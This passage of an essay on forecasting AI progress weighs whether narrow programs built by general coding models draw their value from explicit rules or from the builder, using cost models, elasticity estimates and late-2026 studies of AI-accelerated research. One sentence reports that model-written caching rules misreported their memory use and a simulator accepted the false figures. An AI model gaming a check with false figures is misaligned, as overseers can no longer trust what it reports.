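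Gwern's economic argument is that people slow things down. If human checks take up a share *h* of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person can become at most twice as fast by speeding up the rest. As the machine's part gets faster, there is more to gain from removing the person.

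The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line that separates two classes, to within an error of *ε*. With randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly 1/*ε* of them. If it can pick each example, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only about log₂(1/*ε*). For an error of one in a thousand, it needs about ten examples instead of a thousand. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

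Coding agents are good evidence for this argument because they use the result of each experiment to choose the next. How much this helps varies, though, and GPT-6 Astra's programs for a cooking game did nearly as well without any testing.

Gwern expected general learners to design the specialists. Gwern's essay describes a service to which a user uploads examples and a measure of how serious different mistakes are. A top-level network then designs a suitable network, using what it learned from thousands of earlier ones. Coding agents do something similar, but this service would produce only trained networks. The essay also reproduces a list by Google's Jeff Dean of places where learning could take over, "Anywhere We're Using Heuristics To Make a Decision!", which includes caches. But when Dwivedula and colleagues used language models to improve caches, the models wrote new heuristics. Gwern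 was therefore largely right about what would design specialists, but too confident that the specialists would be neural.

In a footnote, the essay quotes a related argument from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought it infeasible to write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, because there are too many tasks and some would change before the work was done. He argued that software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage, especially if it could also develop software. General models have since made special-purpose software cheap to write for tasks with a good simulator. This happened only after general models arrived, as Bostrom's argument implies. Drexler could also cite it as an example of a service that develops services.

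GPT-3 was hard to reconcile with the claim about intelligence, since it became remarkably capable by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing its data or acting on anything. One critic of the essay uses this to argue that training on static data produces most of a model's capability, and that agents are a specialised use of the trained model. Gwern answers that people wrote the text, and people are agents, so a model that learns to predict them also learns to imitate agents. Users connected language models to command lines very soon after the models became available.

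Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now make a similar case in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book. They argue that AI systems behave more like agents as training makes them more effective, and that companies are deliberately building agents because users want them. The spread of coding agents supports both points about builders, but it doesn't show that every product has to be an agent that keeps learning. For example, a flow controller that follows a fixed rule is useful partly because it does nothing else.

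### General AI as readable code

A proposal on an AI safety forum, written when GPT-4 was new, was more optimistic about explicit code than any of these forecasts. It suggested that, for safety, people should have a language model write a readable program to do a job and then use the program in place of the model. People might be able to trust a program after inspecting it, even if they couldn't trust the network that wrote it, just as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author. For example, a medical program written in readable rules might allow someone to verify that no question would lead it to recommend homeopathy.

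The proposal argued, as Weng later did, that the main obstacle to explicit systems was the labour of building them. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had taken a team of experts four years, but many language models working together might put a thousand years of work into such a system over a weekend. The proposal left open whether the method could extend to a job as broad as a chief executive's, but argued that if it could not, efforts to understand a neural network that did the same job would fail too.

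One objection was that a model without general ability would be unlikely to write an explicit program that had it, especially with no examples to learn from. The author agreed, but replied that the purpose was to get something trustworthy out of general AI, not to avoid building it. This answers the objection as far as safety is concerned, but it means the proposal offers no shortcut to general AI.

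The same critic suspected that a general program in readable code would be much harder to build than a general neural network, because intelligence may consist of a huge number of messy details. Another participant gave the example of chess, where a strong player may need to value some random-looking feature of a position only because positions with that feature tend to win. This participant suggested a compromise in which language models would write perhaps a thousand small functions to detect features, and a network would learn to weigh them. Deep Blue's designers had built something similar by hand.

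By 2026 the narrow version of the proposal works in many domains, and the general version doesn't exist. Codex, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the other builders are all far more general than the programs they write. Their explicit programs also do badly on photographs and scanned invoices, as the critics would expect. The evidence so far therefore supports the objection, but nobody has seriously attempted the general version, and failures by today's models can't prove that it's impossible.

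The hope that readable code would be easy to trust has held up less well than the hope that it would be cheap. For example, anyone could have read the caching rules that misreported their memory use, but the simulator still accepted the false figures. A short controller for a liquid film is simple enough to inspect line by line. A program that gave advice on any medical subject would have to be much longer, and checking every way its rules could interact might be nearly as hard as understanding the network that wrote it.

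## Which reading a forecast should use

Hanson and Drexler could each find support in later events, partly because they forecast where ability would come from but gave few dates or prices. The two readings of narrow systems built by general models will have the same problem unless their supporters predict measurable quantities.

### What each reading predicts

| Quantity | Knowledge-engineering reading | Compiled-output reading |
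|---|---|---|
| When a domain is first mastered | When someone finds a way to write down and test its rules | When general models become strong enough builders |
| Cost per use | Very low once the specialist exists | Very low once the specialist exists |
| How evenly domains advance | One field at a time | Many fields soon after each strong new model |
| Dependence on computation | Weak once a competent builder exists | Strong, in both training and building |
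| If access to the builder ends | People go on improving the rules, more slowly | Specialists keep running but stop improving |

Cost per use can't decide between the readings. Someone who only wants to know what the next million decisions will cost can use the break-even formula and ignore the dispute. Both sides also agree that a program would keep working at first if its builder disappeared, as Weng's Breakout program would still score 864 if OpenAI withdrew Codex tomorrow. Both expect narrow systems for games and simulators, where results are easy to score, to come before ones for scanned invoices.

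The two readings imply different things for a forecaster to watch when predicting when a domain will get its first good specialist. Atari supports the compiled-output reading. Researchers have had a simulator for those games for more than a decade, but in 2025 Kuang and colleagues still had to divide up their Breakout program by hand and write hints for it. A year later, Codex needed neither in Weng's unattended runs. Medical imaging supports the knowledge-engineering reading, because a stronger general model doesn't supply the expert markings needed to measure an agent's true score.

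It is hard to test whether progress is even across domains, because everyone expects domains that are easy to score to advance first. Only a comparison among those domains can distinguish the readings. The agents in AAArena got the same kind of feedback in every game, but they came first far more often in games with short rules. This looks like progress field by field, though the number of human opponents may explain some of the difference.

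The two readings disagree most clearly about what happens in the months after the general model that built the narrow systems is no longer available. If explicit knowledge matters most, people can read the rules, repair them and add to them, as engineers always have. If the general model matters most, the narrow systems will stay at their old level and then get worse as their tasks change.

### When computation buys engineering labour

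The readings also differ on how much a forecaster can infer from the price of computation, and a small cost model shows when that price is misleading. Suppose a specialist takes *h* hours of engineering at a wage *w*, plus *k* units of computation for tests at a price *p*. If people do all the engineering, the specialist costs *wh* + *pk*. Now suppose a coding agent takes over a share *a* of the hours and uses *m* units of computation for each hour it replaces. The cost becomes

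*B* = (1 − *a*)*wh* + *p*(*k* + *amh*)

Consider an example with invented numbers. Building a specialist takes 400 hours of work at $100 an hour, plus 1,000 units of computation for tests. A unit costs $1 in year 0, and the price halves every year. No agent can do the work until year 3, when one takes over 90% of the hours, using 50 units of computation per hour. A company has 5 jobs for which a specialist would be worth $50,000 each, 40 for which it would be worth $12,000 each, and 300 for which it would be worth $2,000 each. The company builds a specialist whenever its value exceeds its cost.

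One forecaster looks only at computation and assumes that the whole cost of a specialist will halve every year.

| Year | Hours automated | Human labour | Computation | Actual cost | Forecast cost | Specialists worth building | Forecast number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $40,000 | $1,000 | $41,000 | $41,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0% | $40,000 | $250 | $40,250 | $10,250 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 90% | $4,000 | $2,375 | $6,375 | $5,125 | 45 | 45 |
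| 6, agent takes over no more | 90% | $4,000 | $297 | $4,297 | $641 | 45 | 345 |
| 6, agent takes over more | 99% | $400 | $325 | $725 | $641 | 345 | 345 |

In year 2 the forecast is far too low, because nearly all the cost is wages and computation can't yet replace the workers. In year 3 it is nearly right, but only because the agent happened to arrive at the right time, so anyone who checked the method that year would have trusted it too much. By year 6 its accuracy depends on how many human hours remain. If they stay at 40, the forecast is wrong by a factor of almost seven, and 300 of the specialists it predicted don't exist. If they fall to 4, it is about right again.

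A forecaster who ignored computation would also do badly. Costs hardly moved for two years, so this forecaster would predict about $40,000 for year 3, more than six times the actual figure.

So a forecast needs two trends, the price of computation and the share of engineering that computation can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, separates them similarly. One parameter describes how quickly better technology increases the research done with each unit of computation (a smaller *m* in the formula above). Another describes how quickly it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do (a larger *a*). The tasks in that model are complements, so making some of them more efficient adds little while others still need a person.

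Most of the human work left in today's experiments is defining success and checking the results. For example, Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the memory figures in their caching rules by hand, and someone had to write the specifications and the correct outputs for the function-calling programs. A stronger model won't necessarily remove this work as fast as it removes programming.

### How easily computation replaces labour

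The cost formula fixes the recipe for a specialist. In practice a laboratory can choose between recipes, for example by running every plausible experiment or by having researchers think harder about which ones to run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. If *K* is computation, *L* is labour, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of computation, then a company that keeps its costs down will choose

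ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

If wages double relative to the price of computation, the company will use four times as much computation per worker when *σ* = 2, only 41% more when *σ* = 0.5, and the same amount when *σ* = 0. Economists call inputs substitutes when their elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one.

The elasticity matters a great deal if AI makes research labour plentiful while the supply of chips stays the same. The standard formula for combining two inputs with a constant elasticity, with equal weight on each, gives these increases in research output:

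| Elasticity | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never more than double, however many AI researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number for leading AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems doing AI research could set off explosive progress without any new hardware. In their model, research labour is

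*L* = *H* + *AK*ᵢₙ꜀/*c*

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *A* the quality of the algorithms, *K*ᵢₙ꜀ the computation available for running AI systems, and *c* the computation one AI researcher needs. Better algorithms therefore produce more labour from the same chips. If *σ* is above one, the process might feed on itself. If it is below one, it stalls for want of computation, unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But in that case human researchers alone could eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

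Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. When they used the raw quantity of research computation, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, which makes computation and labour strong substitutes. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and large experiments close to perfect complements.

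The two results differ because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to researchers' wages. A unit of computation became much cheaper, and companies used far more of it per researcher. But the largest models grew so quickly that one experiment at their scale became more expensive.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of large experiments a company can run never changed. It also leaves little except headcount to explain in the second regression, because the research computation on one side is a fixed fraction of the training computation on the other. The first estimate falls to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when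 they calculate the price of computation differently.

Kwa (2026), in a note that others at the evaluation group METR disagree with, looked instead at the elasticity between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding and other work were strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.3, people would have moved most of their time away from coding, and an eightfold rise would require AI to make each hour of coding about 114 times as productive. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, then their total output has risen by a factor of about √8, or 2.8. The eightfold figure is the most doubtful part, since agents may write more lines to do the same job. Kwa's rough correction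 reduces it to 4.4.

Neither elasticity estimate is based on data about building specialists, but Whitfill and Wu's two assumptions suggest how that work might differ from frontier research. A game of Breakout or a run of a flow simulator doesn't get bigger when the largest general models do. The first assumption, under which plentiful AI labour is useful even with limited computation, therefore probably fits a team building specialists better, while the second may better fit a team training the next general model.

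### Evidence from late 2026

METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

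METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The finding about bottlenecks may matter most to a forecaster, but outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including that analysis (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

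A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from Redwood Research, defines a fourfold increase as being as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large the increase must be. Capability depends on both algorithms and training computation, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the required increase in labour today may be around tenfold.

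Kwa gets 3.5 for what sounds like the same question. Following Greenblatt, Kwa takes the pace of research to be proportional to

labour⁰·⁵⁵ × computation⁰·⁴⁵

and 3.5⁰·⁵⁵ is about 2. Most of the gap between 3.5 and 10 comes from whether one doubles the pace of research or the pace of overall capability, which also depends on training computation. Two people who both accept METR's factor of two can therefore disagree by a factor of three about how much work AI is doing.

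Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same formula to dispute the 80%. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more computation for experiments, and that computation explains part of the acceleration. If labour and research computation grow by the same factor, the formula's exponents imply that 55% of the resulting growth comes from labour, including both people and machines. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share is below half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training computation, because experiments draw on a separate budget. But a forecaster who expects research computation to grow more slowly should expect less acceleration than METR's headline figure.

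OpenAI published its own measurements on November 18. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the overall completion rate was 23% in March, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, so spending on computation already buys a substantial amount of research labour at this one company. It buys some kinds of labour much more readily than others, a difference that a single value for *a* in the cost formula would hide.

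Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He also wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. Someone who forecast those models' capabilities from training computation alone would have started from the wrong number and missed the larger cause, algorithmic progress. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is compatible with his claim about algorithms because researchers need computation to find better ones.

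Gains from better algorithms are also harder to separate from gains from more computation than such accounts suggest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training gets larger, so that gain wouldn't have appeared without the extra computation. Much of the rest may come from better data. Estimates of software progress could be wrong by nearly a factor of ten.

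None of this evidence measures specialist systems directly. METR's index scores general models, and OpenAI counted research tasks without separately recording any narrow programs they may have produced. Kaplan's article is mainly about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning improves skills such as writing code. Pretraining loss could therefore miss much of what makes a model good at building specialist systems. The evidence does show that the models that build these systems are improving quickly, and that labour and computation both contribute.

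### One reading throughout, or one for each question

Forecasters should be held to a single reading, the argument goes, because one who can switch readings can explain any outcome afterwards, crediting explicit knowledge when a specialist does well and the general learner when a new model overtakes it. The compiled-output reading is the natural choice because it covers more of the chain of causes. Better general models make better builders, which make more and better specialists. The knowledge-engineering reading assumes a capable builder and is little help in predicting when the next one will arrive.

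Narrow products and general models are also connected. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose algorithmic discoveries reduced the training time of language models by 1%. If narrow products like this speed up the training of general models, a forecast of general models has to include them. The 1% reduction is small, but the effect might grow.

But the questions people ask about AI progress depend on different quantities. Someone who asks what the best AI system will be able to do in 2028, at any cost, needs to know how general models and the search around them will improve. A list of fields where people have written good rules would be a poor guide to that. Someone who asks how many hospitals or factories will be using specialists in 2028 needs to know what each specialist costs to specify, check and repair. In the invented example, the same agent and the same price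 of computation led to 45 specialists if people still had to work 40 hours on each, and 345 if they didn't.

It is better to choose a reading for each question, provided the forecaster chooses before the results come in and uses the same forecast of general models for both questions. For frontier capability, the forecaster should rely mainly on the compiled-output reading and treat research labour and computation as separate inputs. For cost and spread, the forecaster should use that same forecast to estimate when capable builders will arrive, then check, for each field, whether it has a reliable score and how much human work remains, as the knowledge-engineering reading recommends.

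How much this matters depends on the forecast's horizon. Over a year or two, the remaining human work may shift slowly enough to determine which fields get specialists at all. Over ten years, builders might take over nearly all of that work, and a forecast based on general models and computation would then cover both questions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, experiments, running models and training them as separate possible bottlenecks. A forecaster who expects builders to take over within ten years is assuming that human labour will stop being a bottleneck.

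### Observations that should change a forecast

The most informative test would take away the general model that built the specialists. Researchers could divide a set of working specialists into three groups, one maintained by people with the latest coding agent, one by people with an older agent, and one by people alone. They would change the tasks partway through and measure the scores for at least six months. If the people working alone recovered most of the lost performance and kept finding improvements, a forecaster should move towards the knowledge-engineering reading. If only the groups with agents improved, and the newer agent helped much more than the older one, that would favour the compiled-output reading. The people working alone could not use any other general model, which would be hard to enforce in 2026.

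Companies could learn something similar by recording when each specialist went into use, when they retired it, and whether they did so because the task changed, a better specialist became available, or a general model could do the job directly. The knowledge inside a specialist has little lasting value if retirements cluster after releases of new general models, and more if most specialists survive several releases and retire only when their tasks change. The analysis has to include specialists still in use, because most machine-built ones are very new and an average over only the retired ones would underestimate how long they last.

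A third thing to watch is how spending divides between building specialists and using general models directly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes reporting how much AI research AI performs and how companies allocate their computation. These are the closest measures to that split, but they cover the development of general models, not what customers build with them. A rising share for building would suggest that specialists are spreading, but the share could also fall while they spread if they become cheaper to build. At the costs in the invented example, a company that went from building 10 specialists a year at $6,375 each to 50 a year at $725 each would spend 43% less on building. Forecasters therefore also need to know how many specialists there are and how often people use them.

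The most useful figure for forecasting the spread of specialists would be the human hours spent on each one, but hardly anyone publishes it. OpenAI's November study includes a section on where its researchers spend their time, and firms that build specialists could keep a similar record, with separate entries for programming, defining the score and checking the result. If the hours spent defining scores and checking results fall as quickly as programming hours, forecasts based on general models and the price of computation will become more reliable. If they stay about the same while programming time disappears, the spread of specialists will depend on how many people are available to define scores and check results.
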